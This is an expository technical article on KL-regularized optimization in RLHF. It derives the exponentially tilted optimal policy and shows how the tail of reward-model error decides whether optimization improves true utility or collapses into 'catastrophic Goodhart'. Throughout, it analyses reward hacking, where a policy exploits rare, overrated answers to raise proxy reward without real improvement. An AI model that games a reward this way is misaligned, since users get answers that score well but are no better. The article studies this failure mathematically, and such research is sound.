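# Exponential tilting and reward error: why the tail of the error decides what KL-regularized optimization achieves

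## Optimizing a reward that contains error

KL-regularized optimization trains a system to score highly on some measure while keeping its behaviour close to what it was before training. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage in the training of language models. The measure is almost always imperfect, so optimizing it hard can raise the score without improving anything people wanted. Whether this happens depends largely on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how rare very large errors are.

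### A learned reward and its error

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. People look at pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score each answer. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the Bradley–Terry model perhaps the most widely adopted approach to this step. Under Bradley–Terry, the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one to the other. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

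For each prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers, called a policy. The base policy is the distribution before optimization, usually that of the instruction-tuned model.

The score is a stand-in for what people want, and it can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the examples of long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, and of repeated rare tokens (the word fragments from which a language model builds text), which can raise the score because of some quirk in the reward model's training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) attributes reward errors to insufficient data and human biases, among other causes. Optimization can make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues point out that when the policy shifts during training, the reward model has to score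 different answers, so it must extrapolate.

The analysis rests on one equation. Let V be the true utility of an answer, meaning how good it really is, and let X be the error that the measurement adds. The proxy reward U, which training maximizes, is their sum:

U = V + X

An answer with V = 1 and X = 4 therefore outscores an answer with V = 3 and no error. The equation holds by definition, because X is the difference between the score and the true value. Any assumptions are about how X behaves. A common one is that X and V are independent under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues use it in several theorems but concede that it seems not to hold in practice.

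For a particular answer, V and X are fixed numbers. They are random only because the base policy samples the answer at random. "The distribution of the error" therefore means the distribution of X over the answers that the base policy produces, not variation in the scores a reward model gives the same answer.

### The penalty for leaving the base policy

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the expected log ratio of the new probability to the base probability, taken under the new policy:

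KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π(y) is the new policy's probability of answer y, π₀(y) is the base policy's, and the sum runs over all answers. The divergence is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The base policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, while the new policy gives each with probability 0.5. The KL divergence is

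0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

The order of the two policies matters. With their roles exchanged the result is 0.368.

RLHF subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the expected proxy reward, so that training maximizes

E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The penalty coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the starting policy, so a small β means strong optimization. Suppose answer B scores one point more than answer A, and the policy raises B's probability from 0.1 to 0.5. The expected reward rises by 0.4. At β = 0.5 the penalty is about 0.26, so the change is a net gain, but at β = 1 the penalty is 0.51 and exceeds the added reward.

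A policy can make a rare answer much more likely with only a small KL divergence from the base policy. Suppose the base policy produces some answer once in a million times. A policy that always produces it has a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. A policy that produces it one time in a hundred, and otherwise behaves as before, has a divergence of only about 0.08 nats. If that answer scores a thousand points above the rest, the second policy gains ten points of expected reward.

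In practice, the training code uses the model's answers to estimate the divergence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the code applies the reward model's score at the end of the answer and penalizes each token in proportion to the difference between its log-probabilities under the two policies. Some developers also adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. This makes the method more like a KL budget, which sets a hard limit on the divergence and applies no penalty below it.

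*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It preserves what the base policy has already learned, and it reduces reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues regard the second as the main reason. They argue that a policy that stays close to the base policy keeps producing the kind of answers that the reward model scores reasonably accurately. The penalty also has a mathematical purpose. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, so *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats KL regularization as necessary for a non-degenerate optimal policy.

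Most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty against a reference policy, according to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's book. The main exception is training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code runs. Many developers of reasoning models removed the penalty there because their training runs had grown longer and the reward was harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues also leave out the penalty, but they deal with reward error by correcting the reward signal, and they use KL divergence only to measure how far the policy has drifted.

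The general worry is called Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The standard illustration in RLHF is a controlled 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which used a more reliable "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

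### How quickly large errors become rare

The tail function of X gives, for each threshold x, the probability P(X > x) that the error exceeds x. Only large positive errors matter here, since they push an answer's score up.

The exponential moment of X at a positive number s is E[exp(sX)], the average of exp(sX) under the base policy. Because exp(sX) grows exponentially with X, this average is finite only if large errors are rare enough, so it can be used to test how fast the tail falls. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the moment is 1/(1 − s) when s is below 1 and infinite otherwise. For a standard Gaussian, it is exp(s²/2), which is finite for every s. If the tail falls like a power of x, the moment is infinite for every positive s. Exponential moments matter here because the ideal policy under a KL penalty reweights each answer by exp(U/β).

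A distribution is light-tailed if it has a finite exponential moment for at least one positive s, and heavy-tailed if it has none. Distributions whose exponential moments are finite for every positive s, such as the Gaussian, are super-exponentially light. The exponential distribution is light-tailed but not super-exponentially light, because its exponential moments are finite only for small enough s. *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions* (Foss, Korshunov and Zachary, 2013) shows that a distribution is heavy-tailed exactly when no decaying exponential function bounds its tail.

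The following table sets out the main cases, from a bounded error to a power law.

| Distribution of X | Tail function | x = 5 | x = 20 | x = 100 | E[exp(sX)] is finite for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 (bounded) | 0 beyond x = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | every s |
| Standard Gaussian | roughly exp(−x²/2) / (2.5x) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ | every s |
| Exponential, mean 1 | exp(−x) | 0.0067 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | s below 1 |
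| Weibull, exponent ½ | exp(−√x) | 0.11 | 0.011 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | no positive s |
| Lognormal (ln X is standard Gaussian) | Gaussian tail at ln x | 0.054 | 0.0014 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | no positive s |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 1/x² | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | no positive s |

The last three rows seem out of order because the Weibull error is the most likely of the three to exceed x = 5 and the Pareto error the least likely, but this order reverses at larger values. The lognormal tail overtakes this Weibull tail near x = 470, and the probabilities of exceeding x = 10,000 are about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for the Weibull, 2 × 10⁻²⁰ for the lognormal and 10⁻⁸ for the Pareto. A distribution's class depends on its behaviour at values that a modest sample may never contain.

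A Weibull distribution with tail function exp(−x^a) is heavy-tailed only when the exponent a is below 1. At a = 1 it is the exponential distribution.

An error can also be heavy-tailed when it is the product of several light-tailed factors. Foss and colleagues show that the product of two independent exponential variables is heavy-tailed, and so is the product of three Gaussian ones.

A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible answers, so its reward error is bounded and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

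### Classes within the heavy-tailed distributions

Most results need more regularity than the definition of a heavy tail provides. Two independent errors with the Weibull tail exp(−√x) can sum to more than 100 if one of them exceeds 100 or if both exceed 50. The first case has probability about 9 × 10⁻⁵ and the second about 7 × 10⁻⁷, more than a hundred times smaller. If the exponent is 2 instead of ½, the comparison reverses. For a sum above 10, the probability that both errors exceed 5 is exp(−50), while the probability that one exceeds 10 is about 2·exp(−100).

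If a distribution is subexponential, a very large sum of independent draws from it is almost always due to a single large draw. Foss and colleagues call this the principle of a single big jump. Formally, an error X that takes only positive values is subexponential if P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows, where X₁ and X₂ are independent copies of X. The limit is 2 because either copy can be the large one.

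Regularly varying, or Pareto-type, distributions have tails that fall like a power of x, up to factors such as ln x that change slowly. For the Pareto distribution in the table, doubling the threshold always divides the tail probability by four. Every regularly varying distribution is subexponential, and every subexponential distribution is heavy-tailed, but neither converse holds. The lognormal and the Weibull with exponent below 1 are subexponential but not regularly varying. Some heavy-tailed distributions are not subexponential, though Foss and colleagues describe them as distinctly pathological.

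Definitions of heavy tails differ slightly between authors, and an unusual distribution shows why. Let X take only the values 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, each the square of the one before, and let the probability of exceeding each value v be exp(−v). Just below 256, the tail probability is still exp(−16), which is large compared with an exponential tail. At 256 it drops to exp(−256). X has no finite exponential moment for any positive s, so it is heavy-tailed in the sense above. Kwa and colleagues instead require exp(tx)·P(X > x) to tend to infinity for every positive t. With t = ½, this product keeps alternating between very large and very small values, so X is not heavy-tailed by their definition. Their condition is slightly stronger than the lack of exponential moments. The two definitions agree for subexponential distributions, including all three in the lower half of the table.

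The term "sub-exponential" has almost the opposite meaning in work on concentration inequalities, which bound how far a random quantity strays from its mean. There it describes a light-tailed distribution, whose tail falls at least as fast as some exponential. The Gaussian and the exponential distribution are both sub-exponential in this sense, but neither is subexponential in the heavy-tailed sense defined above. From here on, the word always has its heavy-tailed meaning. Some authors also reserve "heavy-tailed" for distributions with infinite variance, which would exclude the lognormal and every Weibull.

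### The question

Lowering β weakens the penalty for moving away from the base policy, so the optimized policy moves further from it to raise U. The KL penalty depends only on how the probabilities of answers change, not on whether an answer scores highly because it is good or because of error in the reward. The true gain, which is the expected true utility V under the optimized policy minus that under the base policy, measures how much the answers improve. Stronger optimization of U might keep increasing the true gain, or the gain might stall. It might even shrink to zero while the proxy reward grows without limit, an outcome that Kwa and colleagues named "catastrophic Goodhart".

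## How a KL penalty reweights the base policy

KL-regularized optimization maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then divides by the sum of these products so that the probabilities add up to one. This formula works only if the sum is finite, which depends on the tail of the reward under the base policy.

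### Deriving the optimal policy

Write E_π for an average under a policy π and E₀ for an average under the base policy π₀. In this notation, the objective from the previous section is

J(π) = E_π[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The exponential tilt of the base policy is the policy

π_β(y) = π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z, where Z = E₀[exp(U/β)].

Z is the partition function, the number that makes the new probabilities sum to one. Suppose that it is finite. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

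U(y) = β · ln Z + β · ln( π_β(y) / π₀(y) ).

The next step is to put this expression in place of U in the objective. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) under π, so the base policy cancels from the two log ratios:

J(π) = β · ln Z + β · E_π[ ln(π_β/π₀) − ln(π/π₀) ] = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The tilt is therefore the unique maximizer, and the highest value of the objective is β · ln Z. Any other policy gives a value lower by exactly β times its KL divergence from the tilt.

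Dymetman's *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) obtains the result in much the same way, without calculus. Balsubramani's *Information on trajectories* (2026) gives a more general identity in which any nonnegative function with a finite, positive average can replace exp(U/β).

### A three-answer example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is mediocre, B is good, and C is no better than A, but an error in the reward model inflates C's score.

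| Answer | V | X | U | Base probability | Tilt at β = 2 | Tilt at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.739 | 0.025 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.201 | 0.138 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.061 | 0.837 |

At β = 2, the weights exp(U/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074. These add up to Z = 1.219, and dividing by Z gives the tilted probabilities. At β = 0.5, the weights are 1, 54.6 and 2,981, so C gets most of the probability even though the base policy produces it only 1% of the time.

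| | Base policy | Tilt at β = 2 | Tilt at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected proxy reward | 0.22 | 0.644 | 3.623 |
| Expected true utility | 0.18 | 0.402 | 0.276 |
| KL divergence from the base policy (nats) | 0 | 0.124 | 3.673 |
| Highest value of the objective, β · ln Z | – | 0.395 | 1.787 |

The true gain is 0.22 at β = 2 but only 0.10 at β = 0.5. As β approaches zero, the policy produces only C, and the expected true utility falls to zero, below that of the base policy.

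We can check the shortfall identity with a policy that always answers C. Its divergence from the base policy is ln 100 = 4.605 nats, so at β = 2 its objective is 4 − 9.21 = −5.21. The tilt gives C a probability of 0.061, so the policy's divergence from the tilt is −ln 0.061, or about 2.80 nats. Multiplying by β gives 5.61, which is the difference between the tilt's objective of 0.395 and −5.21.

### What the tilt changes and what it preserves

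The tilt multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(ΔU/β), where ΔU is the difference in their rewards. Adding a constant to every reward changes Z but not the policy, so it doesn't matter that the Bradley–Terry model determines only differences between scores.

Answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities. The tilt therefore changes how often each level of U occurs, but not the average true utility among answers at that level. The weight exp(U/β) factors into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so if V and X are independent under the base policy, the tilt reweights each by its own exponential and they remain independent.

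An answer with zero probability under the base policy keeps zero probability, however high its reward. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, contrast this with a penalty based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between outputs. Under that penalty, the optimal policy shifts base outputs to nearby ones with higher reward instead of reweighting the outputs the base policy already produces.

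If every error is small compared with β, the tilt under the proxy reward stays close to the tilt under the true utility. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that when no error exceeds ε in either direction, the KL divergence between these two policies is at most 2ε/β, and the probabilities they give to any set of answers differ by at most ½ · (exp(2ε/β) − 1). With β = 1, the bound on the difference in probabilities is 0.11 for ε = 0.1. For ε = 1 it is 3.2, which is no restriction, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. In the paper's experiments on a simulated robot task, two methods with a fixed β fell from over 80% success to almost none, which the paper attributes to this amplification of errors. Both bounds require a limit on the largest error, however rare, so they do not apply when errors are unbounded.

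In practice, developers cannot compute Z exactly, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards the tilted distribution without computing Z, but the policy may still be far from that distribution when training ends.

The formula is much older than RLHF. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) traces the underlying variational principle to a theorem Gibbs published in 1902, and *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) credits Kullback and Sanov with early rigorous treatments. The actuary Fredrik Esscher introduced the same reweighting into insurance mathematics in 1932, and Donsker and Varadhan gave their version of the variational formula in 1975. According to Dymetman's short history, Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) independently derived the exponential form in control theory, with Todorov using a KL divergence as the cost of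 control. Researchers who fine-tune language models later largely rediscovered it. Direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that trains on human comparisons without a separate reinforcement learning stage, relies on the same formula.

### Mean reward, divergence and variance

A single function describes how the tilt changes with the strength of optimization. Let s = 1/β be the tilt strength and let

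K(s) = ln E₀[exp(sU)],

so that K(1/β) = ln Z. Wherever K is finite on both sides of s, its derivative is

K′(s) = E₀[U · exp(sU)] / E₀[exp(sU)],

which is the expected reward under the tilt. The log ratio of the tilt to the base policy is sU − K(s), and averaging it under the tilt gives the divergence:

KL(π_β ‖ π₀) = s · K′(s) − K(s).

In the three-answer example, s = 0.5 gives K = 0.198 and K′ = 0.644, so the divergence is 0.322 − 0.198 = 0.124 nats, as in the table.

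The derivative of the divergence is s · K″(s), because the two K′ terms cancel. K″(s) is the variance of U under the tilt. This variance is positive unless all answers have the same reward, so stronger tilting always raises both the expected reward and the divergence. Dong and colleagues prove these identities for bounded rewards.

As s increases, the expected reward rises at the rate K″(s) and the divergence at the rate s · K″(s). A small increase in divergence therefore adds reward at a rate of 1/s = β per nat, which matches the penalty of β per nat in the objective.

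For small s, the expected reward rises by about sσ² and the divergence is about s²σ²/2, where σ² is the variance of U under the base policy. Eliminating s gives a rise of about σ · √(2 · KL). With σ = 1, the expected reward rises by about 0.2 at a divergence of 0.02 nats. Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2017), in *How biased is your model?*, derive this approximation for rewards whose exponential moments are finite near zero, and *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) shows that no other policy does better in the limit of small divergence. Finite variance alone is not a sufficient condition, because a lognormal reward has finite variance but the square-root rule does not limit what a policy can gain from its heavy tail.

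### When the partition function is infinite

If Z is infinite, the tilt does not exist, because dividing by Z would give every answer probability zero. The objective then has no upper bound. To see this, cap the reward at n by setting Uₙ = min(U, n), and let πₙ be the tilt by the capped reward, with partition function Zₙ. This is finite because Uₙ never exceeds n, and so

E_πₙ[U] − β · KL(πₙ ‖ π₀) ≥ E_πₙ[Uₙ] − β · KL(πₙ ‖ π₀) = β · ln Zₙ.

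As n grows, Zₙ tends to Z, which is infinite, so the right-hand side grows without bound. *Quantification of Model Uncertainty on Path-Space via Goal-Oriented Relative Entropy* (Birrell, Katsoulakis and Rey-Bellet, 2019) uses the same capping step to extend the variational formula to unbounded quantities.

A simpler policy shows that even a strict penalty can fail to keep the objective bounded. This policy produces only answers with a reward above n, in the same proportions as the base policy, so its divergence from the base policy is −ln P(U > n). If P(U > x) = 1/x² for large x, the divergence is 2 ln n nats and the objective is at least n − 2β ln n. At β = 10, this lower bound is about 8 for n = 100 and about 862 for n = 1,000.

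When Z is infinite, no policy is optimal. Many sequences of policies keep increasing the objective, and the objective alone does not determine which one training will follow or what happens to the true utility.

When Z is finite, the only exception is the case where the average of U under the tilt is infinite. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) rules this out by also requiring the average of |U| · exp(U/β) under the base policy to be finite. For example, suppose that β = 1 and that the reward under the base policy has a density proportional to exp(−x)/x² for x above 1. The tilt then has a density proportional to 1/x², which has a finite integral, so Z is finite, but an infinite mean. The expected reward and the divergence are both infinite, so the objective is undefined at the tilt. Other policies can get arbitrarily close to β · ln Z, but none reaches it.

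### The largest reward within a KL budget

The identity for the objective also shows how much reward a KL budget allows. For every β with a finite Z, no policy has an objective above β · ln Z. Rearranged and written in terms of s, this means that

E_π[U] ≤ ( K(s) + KL(π ‖ π₀) ) / s.

The inequality holds for every positive s at which K is finite, so the best limit comes from the most favourable s. With a budget of d nats, the expected reward cannot exceed

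the infimum over s > 0 of ( K(s) + d ) / s.

Gourgoulias and colleagues prove that, for small enough budgets, the tilt whose divergence equals d attains this limit. In the three-answer example, no policy within 0.124 nats of the base policy has an expected reward above 0.644, the value the tilt reaches at β = 2.

On a graph of K, the ratio (K(s) + d)/s is the slope of the line from (0, −d) to (s, K(s)). The slope is smallest when the line is tangent to the curve. *Measuring Model Risk* (2013) uses this construction to find the worst expected profit of a portfolio when its probability model may be wrong. The same problem appears in robust optimization as finding the worst expected loss, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that the answer has a closed form when the baseline distribution is Gaussian and the loss is linear.

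For large budgets, a tilt with the required divergence may not exist. This can happen when the reward has a maximum. In the example, the tilts approach the policy that always answers C, whose divergence is 4.605 nats, and a budget above that does not raise the expected reward further. Gourgoulias and colleagues give a maximum reward as the only possible reason, but it can also happen when the reward is unbounded. If the reward's density is proportional to exp(−x)/x⁴ for x above 1, the strongest tilt has s = 1 and a divergence of only 0.146 nats. With a larger budget d, the upper limit on expected reward is K(1) + d, or 1.354 + d. Policies can approach this limit, but not reach it, by adding a little probability to ever larger rewards. *Measuring Model Risk* treats budgets that are not "sufficiently small" as a separate case for this sort of reason.

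If the reward is heavy-tailed, K(s) is infinite for every positive s, so the formula gives no finite limit. If the base policy's expected reward is finite, then for any gain G and any KL budget d > 0, some policy raises the expected reward by more than G within the budget. To show this, let β = G/d. Because the objective has no upper bound, some policy raises the expected reward by more than G + βD, where D is its KL divergence from the base policy. If D is at most d, this policy is enough. Otherwise, we can use a mixture that follows this policy with probability d/D and the base policy the rest of the time. KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's divergence is at most (d/D) · D = d. Its expected reward still exceeds the base policy's by more than (d/D) · βD = G.

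Kwa and colleagues prove the same result by an explicit construction, under their slightly stronger definition of a heavy tail. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) points out that the set of distributions within a KL budget may include some with an infinite mean, even when the baseline mean is finite.

### Three conditions on exponential moments

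A KL budget, a fixed penalty and a penalty that shrinks to zero each require a different condition on the reward. These conditions are easy to confuse because they all concern exponential moments.

| Form of optimization | Exponential moments of U that must be finite | Gaussian | Exponential, mean 1 | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL budget of d nats: expected reward has an upper limit | at least one with s > 0 | holds | holds | fails |
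| Fixed penalty β: objective has an upper limit | the one at s = 1/β | holds for every β | holds for β above 1 | fails for every β |
| β falling to zero: objective has an upper limit at every stage | all of them | holds | fails | fails |

A finite KL budget keeps the expected reward bounded only if the reward is light-tailed, while a KL penalty keeps the objective bounded for every β > 0 only if the reward is super-exponentially light-tailed. An exponentially distributed reward with rate 1 meets the first condition but not the second, because its expected value is bounded under every finite budget but the penalized objective is unbounded when β ≤ 1.

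This difference matters for one theorem in the paper by Kwa and colleagues. In that theorem, the true utility and the error are both light-tailed, and the expected true utility under the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. But if either has an exponential tail, the optimal policy ceases to exist before β reaches zero, so the limit cannot be taken. The theorem's conclusion therefore requires all the exponential moments to be finite.

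The conditions apply to the proxy reward U, not to the error X alone. When X and the true utility V are independent, the exponential moment of U is the product of theirs. It is finite only if both are, so a heavy-tailed V makes Z infinite just as a heavy-tailed X does. Without independence, Hölder's inequality still shows that U is light-tailed if V and X both are, and the same holds for super-exponentially light tails. If V and X are both heavy-tailed, they can in principle cancel and leave U light-tailed, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual.

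None of the conditions guarantees that the true utility improves. In the three-answer example, every exponential moment is finite, yet strong optimization still ends with the useless answer C.

### The price of a unit of reward

The reason that tails matter so much is easiest to see as a price in nats. Take the base policy and, with a small probability a, replace its answer with one drawn from those with a reward above x. A policy that drew only from those answers would have a divergence of −ln P(U > x). By convexity, the diluted version has a divergence of at most

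a · ( −ln P(U > x) ).

The expected reward rises by about a · x, or somewhat more. Dividing one by the other gives a price of about

−ln P(U > x) / x

nats for each unit of expected reward. The probability a cancels, so only the tail matters. The following table gives this price for the unbounded distributions introduced earlier.

| Distribution of U | x = 5 | x = 20 | x = 100 | x = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
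| Standard Gaussian | 3.0 | 10.2 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weibull, exponent ½ | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Lognormal | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.092 | 0.0018 |

With a Gaussian tail, larger rewards require more KL divergence per unit of reward because their probability falls faster than exponentially. With an exponential tail, the KL divergence per unit is the same at every reward level. With a heavy tail, it decreases as the reward grows.

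These figures are slightly too high. Kwa and colleagues approximate the divergence as a · ln(a / P(U > x)), which is smaller because the policy uses the rare answers only a fraction a of the time. For the one-in-a-million answer in the previous section, produced one time in a hundred, the simpler estimate is 0.138 nats and the true divergence is about 0.08. With this correction, the divergence still falls for the same tails.

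Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, moving probability to rewards near x raises the objective when the KL divergence added per unit of reward gained is below 1/β. For a Gaussian reward, this ratio is roughly x/2, so moving probability to rewards beyond about 2/β lowers the objective, and the optimal policy's KL divergence from the base policy stays finite. For an exponential reward with mean 1, the ratio is about 1 at every large x, so moving probability to distant rewards lowers the objective if β is above 1 and raises it if β is below 1, with larger rewards raising it more. For a heavy-tailed reward, the ratio eventually falls below 1/β for any β.

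This comparison also shows exactly which exponential moments E[exp(sX)] are finite. Let r(x) = −log P(X > x)/x. The moment is finite for every s below the limit inferior of r(x) as x → ∞, and infinite for every s above it. For the staircase distribution from the previous section, r(x) returns to 1 at each step, but it falls to 16/256, or about 0.06, just below x = 256 and to about 0.004 just below x = 65,536. These dips approach 0, so the moment is infinite for every s > 0.

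Kwa and colleagues' construction for a KL budget gives rewards above a threshold t a total probability of c/t, for some constant c, and then raises t. In the limit, the divergence shrinks to zero while the expected reward stays at least c above its starting level. Suppose the base policy's probability of a reward above x is 1/x² for large x, and c = 10. With t = 100, the new policy gives rewards above t a probability of 1/10, and the divergence is at most 0.92 nats. With t = 10,000, the probability is 1/1,000 and the divergence is at most 0.018 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the divergence is below 0.0003 nats. The expected reward rises by about 20 in each case, because the average reward above the threshold is twice the threshold.

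If the true utility is a standard Gaussian, raising its average by 20 points requires a KL divergence of at least 200 nats from the base policy. If the error is independent of the utility and has the tail 1/x², a policy can raise the average proxy reward by the same 20 points through error alone, with a divergence of less than a thousandth of a nat.

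## Gaussian and lighter errors

If the error is independent of the true utility and both have tails lighter than any exponential, the optimal policy exists for every β, and stronger optimization never lowers the expected true utility. The error still reduces the expected true utility achievable at a given KL divergence, because part of the divergence comes from favouring answers whose scores are too high by mistake.

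### How the tilt separates utility from error

Because the tilt reweights independent V and X separately, the distribution of V changes exactly as it would if there were no error. The function K splits into K_V(s) + K_X(s), the logarithms of the exponential moments of V and X. The true gain is

K_V′(s) − E₀[V].

Nothing in this expression depends on X. At a given β, even a very large error leaves the true gain unchanged. The cost of the error appears in the divergence:

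KL(π_β ‖ π₀) = [ s · K_V′(s) − K_V(s) ] + [ s · K_X′(s) − K_X(s) ].

The bracket with V is the divergence needed to tilt the true utility alone, and the bracket with X is the divergence the error adds. Their sum must stay within the KL budget, so a larger error requires a weaker tilt.

The derivative of the true gain with respect to s is K_V″(s), the variance of V under the tilt. A variance is never negative, so the true gain cannot fall as β decreases.

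### Gaussian utility and Gaussian error

If V and X are both Gaussian, their log moments are quadratic in s, and the formulas become

true gain = var V / β

KL divergence = (var V + var X) / (2β²).

Eliminating β gives the true gain at a KL budget of d nats:

true gain = var V · √( 2d / (var V + var X) ).

The proxy reward meanwhile rises by √( 2d · (var V + var X) ).

With var V = 1, var X = 9 and a budget of 8 nats, the proxy reward rises by 12.65, but the true utility rises by only 1.26. Without error, the same budget would raise the true utility by 4. Tilting the error uses 7.2 of the 8 nats, which leaves 0.8 for the utility. With the error, a true gain of 4 requires 80 nats.

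The same proportions hold at every score. An answer that scores 20 points above average is, on average, 2 points better than usual and overrated by 18. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that the excess score splits between utility and error in proportion to their variances when the noise is Gaussian, and shows that this holds approximately when the noise is confined to a narrow range. The same split applies to any policy that reweights answers by their scores alone. One such policy keeps only answers above a threshold and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. At a KL divergence of 8 nats, it raises the proxy reward by 11.6 and the true utility by 1.16, slightly less than the tilt does.

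Kwa and colleagues checked the Gaussian case by simulation. They drew up to 65,536 samples, kept the one with the highest U, and repeated this 100 times. With a Gaussian error, the true utility of the chosen sample rose steadily with the number of samples.

Gao and colleagues point out that this model cannot explain their experiments. If independent noise of this kind were the only problem, the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy reward, but they saw it fall. They conclude that either the noise breaks the model's assumptions or some other mechanism must be at work. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and utility depend on each other.

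*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives an upper bound of the same square-root form for any sub-Gaussian reward, meaning one whose exponential moments are no larger than those of some Gaussian with the same mean.

### A ceiling from limited data

In the Gaussian model, a larger KL budget always buys more true utility. A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons may not allow this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give each possible answer an independent Gaussian true reward with standard deviation σ, and assume that each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If the training data consist of M comparisons, no policy based on them can gain more than

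σ · √( 2 · min{ d, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other relevant answers, so a policy can at best pick the best of those it has data on. With pM = 1,000, the limit is 3.9σ, and a budget above 7.6 nats does not raise it. A hundred times more data raises it only to 4.9σ.

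Aouad and colleagues also tested the predicted shape of the curve, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

### Errors with lighter tails than the Gaussian

When the error has a lighter tail than the utility, the utility's share of the gain grows as optimization gets stronger. The table shows the true gain for a standard Gaussian V and three errors, each with a standard deviation of 3.

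| KL budget (nats) | No error | Uniform error | Error density falling like exp(−x⁴) | Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.08 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 3.31 | 2.33 | 1.26 |
| 32 | 8.00 | 7.57 | 5.72 | 2.53 |

At a KL divergence of half a nat, the three errors reduce the true gain by almost the same amount, because the effect of a weak tilt depends mainly on the error's variance. At 32 nats, the true gain is 95% of its error-free value with the uniform error, but still only 32% with the Gaussian error.

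The uniform error cannot exceed 5.2, so once the policy mostly produces answers with errors near that limit, further tilting adds little error. The divergence due to the error then grows only like ln s, while the divergence due to the utility grows like s²/2.

An error with density proportional to exp(−x⁴) has no maximum, but it grows slowly as the tilt gets stronger. A tilt of strength s concentrates the error near (s/4)^(1/3), the value that maximizes sx − x⁴. Making the tilt eight times stronger therefore roughly doubles the error, while it multiplies the gain in a Gaussian utility by eight.

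If the error is Gaussian and the utility has a lighter tail, with density falling like exp(−v⁴), the true gain still has no limit, but doubling it takes about 64 times the KL divergence.

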